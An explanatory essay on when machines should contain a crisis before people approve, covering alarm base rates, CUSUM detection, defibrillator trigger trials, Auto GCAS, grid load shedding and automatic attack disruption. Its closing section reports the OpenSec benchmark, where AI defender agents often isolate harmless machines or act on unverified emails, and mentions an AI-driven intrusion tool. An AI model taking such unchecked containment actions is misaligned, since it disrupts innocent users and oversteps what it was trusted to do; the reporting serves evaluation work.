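The technician still needs a value for p, which depends on how common attacks are as well as on the quality of the alarm. Suppose the hospital's software raises an alarm for 99 per cent of attacks and 1 per cent of harmless events. If attacks are much rarer than harmless events, any given alarm is much less than 99 per cent likely to be right.

That ignores the base rate, which is how common attacks are. If one event in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 events include 100 attacks and 99,900 harmless events. The software catches 99 of the attacks but also raises 999 false alarms. About 9 per cent of its 1,098 alarms are right. That is too low to justify isolating the server with the invented costs above, even when analysis takes 30 minutes.

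Stefan Axelsson (1999) applied this reasoning to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a site with a few dozen users whose computers write a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted break-ins a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, so only one record in 50,000 related to an attack. If the software flagged one harmless record in 100,000 and never missed an attack, about two thirds of its alarms would be right. If it caught 70 per cent of attacks, with the same rate of false alarms, 58 per cent of its alarms would be right.

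At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events, only about 2 per cent of alarms would be right, even if every attack were detected. Axelsson thought that if few alarms were right, the person on duty would soon learn to ignore them all. He admits that the probabilities he used were subjective, but the result doesn't depend much on their exact values. When attacks are rare, the share of alarms that are right depends far more on the false alarm rate than on the share of attacks detected.

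Outside news can change the base rate while the alarm stays the same. If the chance that an event is an attack rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100, alarms from the same software are right half the time. M&S's announcement raised the base rate for the Co-op.

A second alarm can help even more. Suppose the hospital installs another program of the same quality that looks at different evidence, and isolates a server only when both raise an alarm. Out of 100,000 events, both would catch about 98 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag only about ten harmless events. About 91 per cent of the joint alarms would be right, which is enough to justify acting first even when the analysis takes two minutes.

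This works only if the programs make their mistakes independently. If half of each program's false alarms come from the same compression jobs, the programs misfire together about 500 times, and only 16 per cent of the joint alarms are right. Even if the jobs cause just one false alarm in ten, slightly under half of the joint alarms are right. Coincidence can mislead people too, as it did with Cloudflare's status page. Before people count a second signal as confirmation, they need to ask what else could have produced both.

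### Waiting for the evidence to add up

So far the technician has had to decide from a single alarm, but monitoring software takes readings all the time, and several weak signs in a row can amount to a strong one. In the problem statisticians call quickest change detection, a stream of data switches from one pattern to another at an unknown moment, and the aim is to notice the change as soon as possible without too many false alarms.

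Without a limit on false alarms, the problem of detecting a change as quickly as possible has a useless solution. *Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video* (2019) points out that the fastest rule would then be to announce a change at the first observation.

The classic method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. For each new reading x, the software works out how probable that reading would be during an attack, f₁(x), and how probable it would be in normal conditions, f₀(x). It takes the logarithm of the ratio between them and adds it to a running total, which never goes below zero:

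Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log(f₁(xₙ) / f₀(xₙ)))

The software raises the alarm when the total W reaches a chosen height, h. Readings typical of an attack raise the total, and normal readings lower it, but never below zero. Without that floor, months of normal readings would build up a large negative total, which an attack would have to cancel out before the alarm went off.

Suppose the hospital's server changes more than a thousand files in 10 per cent of normal minutes and in 80 per cent of minutes during an attack. Such a busy minute is eight times as likely during an attack, so it adds the natural logarithm of 8, about 2.1, to the running total. A quiet minute subtracts about 1.5. With the alarm threshold h set at 6, three busy minutes in a row are enough to raise the alarm, and an attack takes between four and five minutes to detect on average.

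The delay grows roughly in proportion to h, but false alarms become rarer much faster. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives the standard guarantee that the average time to a false alarm is at least e^h readings. *Ultimate limits for quickest quantum change-point detection* (2022), a physics paper, illustrates the trade-off by comparing thresholds of 6 and 22. On the hospital's server, a threshold of 6 guarantees an average of at least 403 minutes (nearly seven hours) of monitoring before a false alarm. A threshold of 22 guarantees about 6,800 years and still detects an attack in roughly 16 minutes.

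Gary Lorden proved that as false alarms become very rare, CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the shortest that any method can achieve, according to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012). But the proof assumes that the software has the right description of both normal conditions and attacks. Adding up evidence removes random noise without correcting errors in those descriptions. For example, a compression job that keeps the server busy for eleven minutes in a row takes the total past 22 and sets off a false alarm on the first night it runs, even though the expected time to a false alarm was 6,800 years.

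The method also takes longer to detect a faint change, as *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) explains, so an attacker who encrypts files slowly enough can go undetected for a long time. More frequent readings can shorten the delay. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) gives an example with a delay of 60 readings, which is two months at one reading a day and one second if a machine takes 60 a second.

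People have to choose h, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. They must decide how many false alarms they would accept to catch an attack a minute sooner, which again depends on C and D. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) argues that the choice matters most where computers control physical equipment, because the damage from an attack there depends directly on how long it goes undetected.

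### Actions that people can't undo

The formula uses a single number for the harm done by a false containment, which hides an important difference between isolating a server and wiping it. Both stop the ransomware, but only isolation lets the technician decide later whether to wipe the server or reconnect it.

Economists call the value of keeping such choices open *option value*. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that someone deciding whether to develop wild land has a reason to wait if more information is coming, because they can build later but can't restore the land afterwards. This is true even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

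For the server, suppose that wiping it needlessly costs £400,000 in lost records, while isolating it needlessly costs £20,000. Suppose also that isolating it lets a real attacker do £20,000 more damage, through other computers, than wiping it would. If the chance of an attack is one half, wiping costs £200,000 on average. Isolating costs £20,000, half from false alarms and half from the extra damage. Being able to change course therefore saves £180,000 on average, and wiping at once makes sense only if the technician is more than 95 per cent sure of an attack.

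Option value can also be a reason to act quickly, because delay destroys choices too. Nobody can recall data that a thief has copied, and doctors can't revive brain tissue that a stroke has killed. Arrow and Fisher's developer loses little by leaving the land alone for another year, but in a crisis it is often unsafe to wait. The European field guide's advice to leave as many options open as possible therefore favours an early action that stops the irreversible harm and that people can reverse, rather than doing as little as possible.

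Reversing an action also takes time and money. Colonial's staff shut the pipeline in about fifteen minutes but needed five days to begin restarting all of it. Estimates of C should include the restart, which may cost more than the stop.

### When nobody knows the odds

All of this assumes that people can roughly estimate p and D, but they can't in what Snowden and Boone call chaos. Decision theorists have proposed several rules that don't need probabilities, and two of them lead to different decisions about the server.

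The worst-case rule, associated with the statistician Abraham Wald, compares the worst that could happen under each action and picks the least bad. Suppose that isolating the server costs £20,000 whether or not there is an attack, so the worst result of isolating it immediately is a £20,000 loss. The worst result of analysing for 30 minutes first is a £170,000 loss, since the hospital suffers the damage and has to isolate the server anyway. With a two-minute analysis, it is £30,000. The rule favours isolating immediately in both cases, and would do so for any delay, even one second.

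Leonard Savage, another statistician, proposed looking at regret, the difference between what an action costs and what the best action would have cost with hindsight. The regret is £20,000 for isolating the server needlessly and £150,000 for analysing for 30 minutes during a real attack, so someone choosing between the two should isolate. But the regret for a two-minute analysis is at most £10,000, so in that case they should analyse first.

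Savage's rule seems more sensible, but it means isolating whenever C is smaller than D × T, which is the same condition the earlier formula gives when p is one half. The rule is supposed to work without probabilities, yet it gives the same answer as assuming that real and false alarms are equally common. Base rates suggest that this assumption is often far from true. People who know that nine alarms in ten are false would ignore useful information by following the rule.

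Both rules also need some estimate of the harm, D, and the worst-case rule needs a limit on it. If the technician can imagine an attack that destroys the hospital, almost any precaution seems minor by comparison. But the technician can also imagine the precaution causing serious harm. Isolating the wrong server might cut off the records of a patient who is about to receive a drug they are allergic to. A technician following the rule would then choose whichever action has the less frightening imagined outcome, and people under stress aren't good judges of that.

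A less ambitious method holds up best, which is to work backwards from the number people do know. The hospital can measure C, the cost of a needless isolation, before any attack by disconnecting a server in a drill. If C is £20,000 and the technician thinks the chance of an attack is at least one in 20, acting first is worthwhile as long as the delay would do more than £380,000 of damage. The technician doesn't need to know whether the damage would be £1 million or £10 million, because both are above that threshold. If C is only £200, the threshold drops to £3,800, and even a very uncertain technician can act with some confidence. A plan to shut down every system in the hospital would need much better evidence.

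This also suggests that the advice to act first in chaos is fairly safe when the action has small downsides and can be reversed, whatever the odds turn out to be. When the downsides are large, not knowing p and D isn't a reason to act.

### A trial of when to fire

Heart specialists have tested different triggers by random assignment, which hardly anyone else has done. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator, or ICD, treats dangerously fast heart rhythms without waiting for a doctor, because they can kill within minutes. It usually tries a burst of rapid pacing first, which is painless, and gives an electric shock if the rhythm continues. But hearts also beat fast for less dangerous reasons, and an ICD that misreads the rhythm may treat someone who doesn't need it.

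The MADIT-RIT trial, which Arthur Moss and colleagues published in 2012, compared three ways of setting the trigger. It included 1,500 patients who were at risk of sudden cardiac arrest and were getting their first device. The settings differed in which heart rates led to treatment and how long the fast rhythm had to last:

| Setting | 170–199 beats a minute | 200–249 beats a minute | 250 or more |
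|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 1 second |
| High-rate | No treatment | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 2.5 seconds |
| Delayed | Treat after 60 seconds | Treat after 12 seconds | Treat after 2.5 seconds |

The delayed setting resembles the formula because it allows more time for analysis when each second of waiting is likely to do less harm. The high-rate setting requires stronger evidence before treatment.

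The risk of a first inappropriate treatment from an implantable defibrillator was 79 per cent lower with the high-rate setting and 76 per cent lower with the delayed setting than with the conventional one, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Review of Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality with ICD Programming (MADIT-RIT)* (2014). Most of the reduction was in inappropriate pacing, but inappropriate shocks also fell by about half.

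The risk of death was also 55 per cent lower with the high-rate setting (95 per cent confidence interval 15 to 76 per cent lower). It was 44 per cent lower with the delayed setting, but the interval just included no difference. Fainting, the most obvious danger of waiting, was slightly more common with both new settings. The differences could easily have been due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the risk with the high-rate setting.

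Nobody is sure why fewer patients died. The American College of Cardiology's review concludes that inappropriate or unnecessary treatment itself carries a risk of death. That is plausible, but the trial assigned patients to settings, so it can't show which of the treatments they avoided would have harmed them. Deaths were also a secondary outcome. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) had more cautiously called the results "hypothesis generating". *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, by Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues, later described the cause of the reduction as incompletely evaluated.

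Appropriate pacing, given for rhythms that did come from the ventricles, also fell, from 111 cases with the conventional setting to 38 with the high-rate setting and 20 with the delayed one. Apparently many of these rhythms stopped by themselves, so treating them was unnecessary even though the diagnosis was correct. For decisions of this kind, p should be the probability that a threat is real *and* will keep doing harm if nobody intervenes, which may be much lower than the probability that it is real.

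In an editorial quoted in Stuart's conference report, *AHA*, the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff recommended, as a general lesson, "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy", and accepted that devices would then miss some important rhythms. Taken literally, his advice goes further than the trial, in which every setting treated the fastest rhythms within 2.5 seconds. Moss and colleagues found that it was better to wait longer or ignore the slower rhythms. They tested when a device should act, and did not compare automatic treatment with leaving the decision to a doctor.

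Current guidance largely follows these results. For patients who have never had a dangerous rhythm, it recommends treating only rates of at least 188 beats a minute, and waiting at least 6 to 12 seconds or 30 heartbeats before treatment. It also recommends using software to distinguish ventricular rhythms from less dangerous ones at rates up to 230. The evidence is weaker for patients who have already survived a dangerous rhythm.

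Doctors have since reported cases in which devices with the recommended settings failed patients. Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2020) revised the instructions for particular manufacturers' devices to make such failures less likely, in *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*. But they warn against letting individual cases outweigh trials and large registries. Patients never learn that they avoided a needless shock, while a device that fails to treat a deadly rhythm records the event in detail. Anyone who adjusted the trigger after each bad case would therefore keep making it more sensitive and see only the lives this saved.

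Doctors have been slow to adopt the new settings. *Adherence to consensus-based implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming and impact on therapy delivery* (Perrotta, Calò and colleagues, 2026) examined the devices of 4,021 patients in Italy. Before 2020, only 0.3 per cent of devices met all the criteria for the high-rate strategy. Boston Scientific, the manufacturer, changed its default settings in June 2020, and by 2023 the share had risen to 15 per cent. Over any given period, devices with the high-rate settings gave a first treatment to about half as many patients, but the study had no data on deaths. Two of its authors work for Boston Scientific.

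Doctors rarely changed the trigger once a device was in use. Between the first check and the last, the number of devices that met all the high-rate criteria rose from 179 to 183.

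## What is the case for letting machines contain a crisis at once?

Few people object to an implanted defibrillator acting without a doctor's permission, because no doctor could arrive in time to give permission. People who want machines to contain other crises similarly argue that human approval would come too late. They add that engineers can check in advance what a simple machine will do.

### Inside a protective device

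Many homes have a residual-current device in the fuse box. It cuts off the electricity when current leaks out of a circuit, perhaps through someone who has touched a live wire. Its sensor is a coil that compares the current flowing out with the current flowing back. In the usual European household version, a difference of 30 milliamps triggers the device to open a switch within three tenths of a second.

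A *latch* then holds the switch open. Opening the switch stops the leak that set off the device, so without a latch the device would restore the power to somebody still holding the wire. People look for the cause while the circuit is dead. Someone then *resets* the device by pushing the switch back by hand, ideally after finding and unplugging the faulty kettle.

In factories and power stations, where one bad sensor could stop production or miss an emergency, engineers install several and set how many must signal an emergency before the system acts. Suppose each sensor has a one in 100 chance of raising a false alarm and the same chance of missing a real emergency. With two sensors, either of which can trigger the action, the chance of a miss falls to one in 10,000, but the chance of a false alarm nearly doubles. If both sensors must agree, the chance of a false alarm falls to one in 10,000,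 but the chance of a miss nearly doubles. With three sensors and a rule that two must agree, the chance of each error is about three in 10,000 (3q² − 2q³, where q is the chance that one sensor is wrong).

As with the hospital's two alarm programs, voting helps only if the sensors fail independently. If one fault in twenty affects all three at once, say because the same technician miscalibrated them, shared faults alone cause errors five times in 10,000, more than the vote would let through if the sensors failed independently.

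### Why a fixed rule is easier to test

An electrician can test a residual-current device by leaking 15 milliamps, which should leave the power on, and then 30, which should cut it off in time. The correct behaviour is defined in advance, so the device either passes or fails. Because it responds to only one quantity, a few tests cover nearly all the conditions it can encounter, and its behaviour won't change from year to year unless a part wears out.

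Judgement is much harder to test. A fire commander may respond to the colour of the smoke, the sound of a room or something a neighbour said, and nobody can list every combination. Two experts may disagree about the right decision even after the fire is out, and a tired commander may decide differently from a rested one.

Engineers can also test a fixed rule far more times than anyone could test a fire lieutenant in burning kitchens, which lets them put an upper limit on how often it fails. The US Air Force has a system that pulls fighter aircraft up before they hit the ground. In tests that ended in 2010, it made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*. If a device has no failures in n independent tests, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, which here is one in 560.

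That calculation assumes that the tests resemble real emergencies. Tests also show only whether a device follows its rule, and the rule may not cover every danger. A working residual-current device won't protect someone who touches the live and neutral wires together, because all the current that flows out also flows back.

### Five seconds in Chicago

A very short automatic action took place in the futures market on 6 May 2010, the day of the "flash crash". A fund manager was using an algorithm to sell E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Between 2:32 and 2:45 pm, the algorithm sold about 35,000 of them, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Other investors were selling too, and there were too few buyers. The price fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes.

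Many traders leave stop-loss orders with an exchange, instructing it to sell if the price drops to a certain level. In a fast fall, each such sale can push the price down to the level of the next order. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) had software called Stop Logic to interrupt this chain. At 2:45:28 it paused trading for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not match them (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose. Slides from the American securities regulator, the SEC (2010), date the rebound from the pause.

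The pause began exactly when the contract reached its lowest price of the day. A rule that acts at extremes will often act just before a recovery, whether or not it causes one, and one afternoon is not enough evidence to tell whether this pause did. But the fund manager's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, while the market was rising, as FOW notes. So the price recovered because buyers returned, not because the big seller had left. The pause gave buyers a chance to return before more stop-loss orders took effect.

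The pause covered only the futures. From about 2:45, buyers also disappeared from many individual shares, some of which briefly traded for a cent. An official advisory committee later decided that the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

Under its current rule, described in CME Group's *Velocity Logic*, the exchange still pauses a market when the price moves too far within a set time, so that traders can ["re-establish the proper market prices"]. American share-index futures also have a slower rule. A move of more than 3.5 per cent within an hour overnight stops trading for two minutes, according to CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*.

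### Pulling up before the ground

The Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, gives clearer evidence, because it is easier to say what would have happened without it. Shapiro describes a student pilot who passed out during a very tight turn in an F-16. The aircraft fell from more than three miles up to under 4,400 feet within seconds, while the instructor radioed the student to recover. With less than four seconds left before impact, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and put it into a climb. The instructor learned only from the flight recording that the student was still unconscious when this happened.

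The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it takes over, rolls the wings level, climbs and then hands back control. Its designers gave it three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that pulled up whenever there was any doubt. The designers therefore made the actual system wait until the last instant, as explained by the AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that developed it with Lockheed Martin. Waiting also improves the diagnosis. A pilot who is flying low deliberately will normally have pulled up by then, so most of those who haven't are unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else.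 The system doesn't need to identify the cause, because climbing helps in all three cases.

The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to F-16s in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Shapiro counts four pilots saved by 2016, when more than 600 aircraft had the system. The defence publisher Mönch put the total at eight after about five years of service. The Air Force had expected the system to save ten over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet, so that forecast was probably too low. Crashes of the kind Auto GCAS is designed to prevent account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to DVIDS's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024).

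These counts come from the Air Force and people close to the programme. A few of the pilots might have recovered on their own at the last moment, but an unconscious pilot four seconds from the ground almost certainly would not have.

The programme nearly ended before any of this. The Air Force had a working version in the early 1990s but halted it because of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the study behind the decision had counted accidents without accounting for hours flown. When he included the hours, he found that most deaths in fighters happened because pilots reacted too slowly or could not react at all.

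### Cutting off a million customers

Electricity grids use automatic actions that harm people who did nothing to cause the problem. Power stations must produce as much electricity as customers use. If several stations fail together, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency of the supply drops below its normal value (50 hertz in Europe). If it drops too far, the generators disconnect to avoid damage, and the whole grid can go dark. To prevent this, relays in local substations measure the frequency and cut off blocks of customers in stages as it falls, which engineers call *load shedding*.

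The first stage operated in Britain on 9 August 2019. Lightning struck a transmission line just before five in the afternoon, and a large offshore wind farm, a gas power station and many small generators stopped supplying power within moments of each other. The grid operator had reserves to cover a loss of about 1,000 megawatts, but the grid lost nearly 1,900. In little more than a minute the frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, and the relays cut off about 1.1 million customers. The frequency was back to normal within about four minutes, and everyone had power again within about 45 minutes.

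Nobody in a control room could have chosen which million customers to disconnect in the seconds available. Engineers had made that choice years earlier, when they decided which lines each relay would cut and at what grid frequency. The relays couldn't take account of who was on those lines that afternoon, and Newcastle Airport also lost power.

The longest disruption came from a badly chosen reset on commuter trains. Dozens of trains around London were designed to shut down when the grid's frequency fell below 49 hertz. Drivers could restart some, but others stayed locked until a technician came, so passengers were stuck long after the grid had recovered.

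### Disrupting an attack automatically

Computer security companies now sell the same kind of protection against intruders. Microsoft's version, called automatic attack disruption, combines signs from email, user accounts and individual computers. When those signs indicate a likely attack, the software isolates the computer or suspends the account, and staff can undo either step.

In October 2023, Microsoft said its automatic disruption software had saved more than 6,500 devices from encryption since August. Its *Digital Defense Report* (2024) states that customers had 2.75 times as many encounters with ransomware gangs as a year earlier, while the share of attacks that reached encryption had fallen by more than two thirds in two years. Microsoft attributes part of that fall to automatic disruption.

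These are a seller's claims about its own product. No outsider can check which devices the attackers would have encrypted, and a count of saved devices is hard to judge without a count of the computers and accounts the software cut off by mistake. Over the same years, many gangs also turned to stealing data without encrypting anything, which would have lowered the encryption figures even without the software.

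The need for speed is better documented, though many of the figures also come from security companies. CrowdStrike measures *breakout time*, the time between an intruder's first access to a network and their first move to another computer on it. Its *Global Threat Report* (2026) puts the average for criminal gangs at 29 minutes in 2025, down from 48 minutes the year before. The fastest case took 27 seconds. The average leaves out intruders who never got beyond the first computer.

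AI tools have probably shortened these times further in 2026. On 13 November the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free program that connects AI models to hacking tools and lets them carry out multi-step intrusions. Its maker intended it for penetration testing, in which companies pay people to find weaknesses in their networks. Some attackers using it went from choosing a target to gaining administrator privileges in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). The program may well set off alarms, but it leaves defenders little time to coordinate a response.

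International Business Times' *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) points out that three hours is the FBI's fastest case, not an average. The three hours are also counted from an earlier point than CrowdStrike's figure, so they don't mean that ARTEX is slower than an ordinary gang. For defenders, the number of attacks may matter as much as their speed, since the tool lets a small group run several at once.

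### Patch now or disconnect

An emergency in October 2026 showed that AI can speed up one part of an attack while people still have time to respond. PHP is the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. UA.News' *CISA confirms exploitation of two critical PHP vulnerabilities* reports that its developers had known about two flaws for two years but had not fixed them because nobody had found a practical way to exploit them. In August, researchers at two security companies used AI models to work out how an attacker could take over a server without logging in. Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline* reports that one of the companies, Calif, accidentally published a video of its method on 20 October.

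PHP's developers released a fix the next day. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told American organisations to install it immediately or take their systems offline. CISA had seen no exploitation at that point, though the NSA thought it likely, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA Urge Immediate Patching of PHP2Shell Flaws*.

Many organisations abroad had similar advice and disconnected first. The Straits Times' *Governments, companies take websites offline over PHP flaws* lists German federal sites, Finnish public services, Dutch hospitals and the Port of Rotterdam. Several said they had seen no sign of an attack. MercoPress' *Global alert over two critical PHP flaws forces government websites offline* (2026) reports that the Netherlands also took down DigiD, the system residents use to identify themselves to the government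 online.

Attackers tried to use the flaws millions of times within hours, according to Cloudflare's chief executive in ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*. MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* reports that CrowdStrike had seen no successful attacks by 23 October, because attackers had to adapt the method to each server's software. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* that two other security companies announced successful attacks and then withdrew the claims. The first confirmed success appears to be an attack about a week into the crisis on a decoy server that researchers had set up, according to Jones (2026) in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*.

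Disconnecting was still a reasonable choice on 21 October. The flaws were real, code that claimed to exploit them was already public, and an organisation that could install the fix within a day lost its website for only a day. But people made that choice, each organisation weighing what it stood to lose either way, and they turned out to have days to act. An automatic rule that cut off every vulnerable server when the warning came out would have removed a large part of the web to stop attacks that mostly failed. Repairs were slow, and almost a week later 32.5 million PHP services were still running vulnerable versions, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026).

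### Should a person approve every action?

The obvious alternative is to let machines raise the alarm but require a person's approval before they act. Its supporters often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983. A new satellite system reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false reports.

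Help Net Security's *Who will be the Stanislav Petrov in your organization?* argues from Petrov's case that companies should keep human judgement between an AI system's conclusions and its actions. That goes somewhat further than the case supports. Petrov had no power to launch anything, and his superiors might have doubted the warning themselves. He later said his confidence that night was about fifty-fifty, and people remember him because he was right.

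He does show what makes an approver valuable, though. He knew something about American strategy that the satellites couldn't measure, and he had a few minutes to think. Above all, a mistaken counterattack would have been catastrophic and irreversible. That made C in the formula for acting first so large that almost no probability of a real attack would have justified an automatic response.

The same formula can show how long approval is worth waiting for. Let r be the share of false containments that the approver stops, and T the minutes the approver takes. Approval pays when:

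(1 − p) × r × C > p × D × T

In the hospital's invented figures, a needless isolation costs £20,000, ransomware does £5,000 of damage a minute, and alarms are right 9 per cent of the time. An attentive technician who stops 80 per cent of the false containments is worth waiting for if the answer comes within about 32 minutes. One who approves nearly everything, and stops only 10 per cent, is worth waiting for only if the answer comes within about four minutes. Both limits assume that the technician never refuses to isolate a server that is really under attack, and would be shorter if that sometimes happened.

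So the case for approval depends on how attentive approvers stay, and the evidence on that is discouraging. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Barbara Drew and colleagues counted the alarms in five intensive care units. Each bed produced 187 audible alarms a day, about one every eight minutes, which is too many for a nurse to treat each as an emergency and still do other work. The researchers checked more than 12,000 alarms for dangerous heart rhythms and found that 89 per cent were false.

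People may also agree with a machine when they have good reason not to. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with students in a simple flight simulator. When a usually reliable computer recommended a wrong action, the students took it about two thirds of the time, even though accurate gauges contradicted it. Trained staff might do better, but they have to approve far more recommendations than the students did. *Assume autonomy*, an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, uses the term "operational liability" for a disengaged analyst who approves actions without context.

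Requiring human approval can also mean that nobody acts at all. In 2013, criminals stole 40 million card numbers from the American retailer Target. Its security software had detected the malware and could have deleted it automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers* (2014). An overseas monitoring team passed on the warning, but staff at headquarters did nothing. Security staff commonly switched this function off because they wanted to make the final decision themselves. The Irish health service's antivirus software was also set only to monitor. People had time to respond to both attacks, but automatic action would have helped because it didn't depend on anyone deciding that an alert mattered.

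Letting people override a machine's action gives up less than requiring them to approve it first. An F-16 pilot can cancel an automatic recovery, and a security analyst can reconnect a computer that the software has isolated. People then use their judgement on a situation that has stopped getting worse. This works only if they can still undo the action once they have judged it.

### What the successes share

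The pause, the recovery system and the relays all respond to the harm itself, or to something very close to it: a price falling sharply, an aircraft about to hit the ground, a frequency near the point of collapse. None of them has to identify the cause, and the action helps whatever the cause is. They resemble the nuclear procedures written after Three Mile Island in this respect.

Their actions also end soon. A needless pause would have delayed traders by five seconds, and a needless recovery interrupts a pilot's flying for a few moments. Load shedding is much more disruptive, so engineers set the trigger well below the normal frequency and cut off only a small share of customers at first.

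Attack disruption has some of these advantages. Isolating a computer is quick to reverse, and encryption can spread before people have time to meet and agree on a response. But the software has to infer an attack from indirect signs, which ordinary work can also produce. Attackers can also buy the same product and practise against it, while the terrain the F-16's system has to avoid doesn't adapt. The software's past performance is therefore a weaker guide to its future performance than the F-16 system's is. The argument for automatic action is good for one laptop or one account, but weakens as the action affects more people.

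Other crises have almost none of these features. No small, reversible response to a missile warning would stop the missiles. In an epidemic, officials have days or weeks to choose a restriction, and the harm it does depends on how people live. When the Netherlands took DigiD offline, the flaw had a severity score of 9.2 out of 10, but the score didn't measure how many people needed to reach a government service that day.

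## How well do AI agents judge when to contain?

The engineers who design a residual-current device decide what counts as a fault and how the device will respond years before anyone touches a live wire. An *AI agent*, an AI model that pursues a task by choosing and using tools over several steps, has to make both decisions during the incident. Besides counting files, an agent in charge of the hospital's suspect server could look up which jobs were due to run at two in the morning and read alerts from neighbouring computers. It could then leave the server connected if the compression job explained the activity. If nothing explained it, the agent would choose which machine to isolate or which account to suspend, and when.

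An agent might avoid many of the false containments that a crude trigger causes. But its judgement, like a person's, is hard to test because nobody can list every log entry and email it may have to read. Its supplier can also change how it behaves by updating the model, and some of the text it reads comes from the attackers.

### A break-in with 15 steps

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four AI models as defenders of a simulated company network. The attacker, played by another AI model, follows much the same course every time. It sends a deceptive email, logs in with a stolen password, moves to another computer, opens confidential data and tries to copy it out. The software allows it only moves that fit the current stage. The attack advances while the defender investigates, and the episode ends after 15 steps.

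The defending agent can search the logs, open an email or read an alert. It can also isolate a computer, block a web domain or reset a user's account, and it finishes by submitting a report. Barnes scored containment on what the agent did, regardless of what it wrote in its report. A correct action earned one point and a wrong one lost half a point, up to a limit. The agent also earned points for identifying details of the attack and lost a tenth of a point for every step.

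Each model played 40 episodes:

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Containments made after checking evidence | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 10.6 |

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat correctly. But they often also acted on something harmless in the same episode, as if the hospital technician had unplugged the infected server and then the healthy one next to it. Barnes calls this a failure of restraint rather than detection.

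Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears the most careful of the four models largely because it acted less often. It contained something in 25 episodes and made at least one mistake in 18 of them, or 72 per cent, compared with 70 to 82.5 per cent for the other models. In the remaining 15 episodes, it left a real attack uncontained but lost no points, because the scoring does not penalise missed containment.

The headline rates also overstate the extent of the errors, because a single wrong action counts against the whole episode. All four models took roughly two wrong actions for every five correct ones. Whether a company could accept that depends on how much harm the wrong actions do, but OpenSec deducts the same half point for each. In Barnes's example, GPT-5.2 acted before the attacker had moved to a second computer. A company that can reconnect a laptop in five minutes might reasonably prefer an agent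 that acts this early to one that waits until step ten or does nothing.

### Looking at the evidence first

Barnes uses the term "evidence-gated action rate" for the share of containment actions that an agent took after fetching trusted evidence about that particular target. For example, isolating a laptop counts if the agent first read a verified log entry about it, but not if the agent acted because an unverified email mentioned it. Three of the four models made this check before fewer than half of their containment actions.

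But an agent can fetch evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. Barnes later extended the test to eight models in *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked before 72.2 per cent of its actions, more than any other model, and still made a wrong containment in 92.5 per cent of episodes. Its predecessor checked far less often and had about half that error rate. A public league table, *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index*, ranks models by how often they check. It also lists false containments beside each score, and a buyer should read that figure first.

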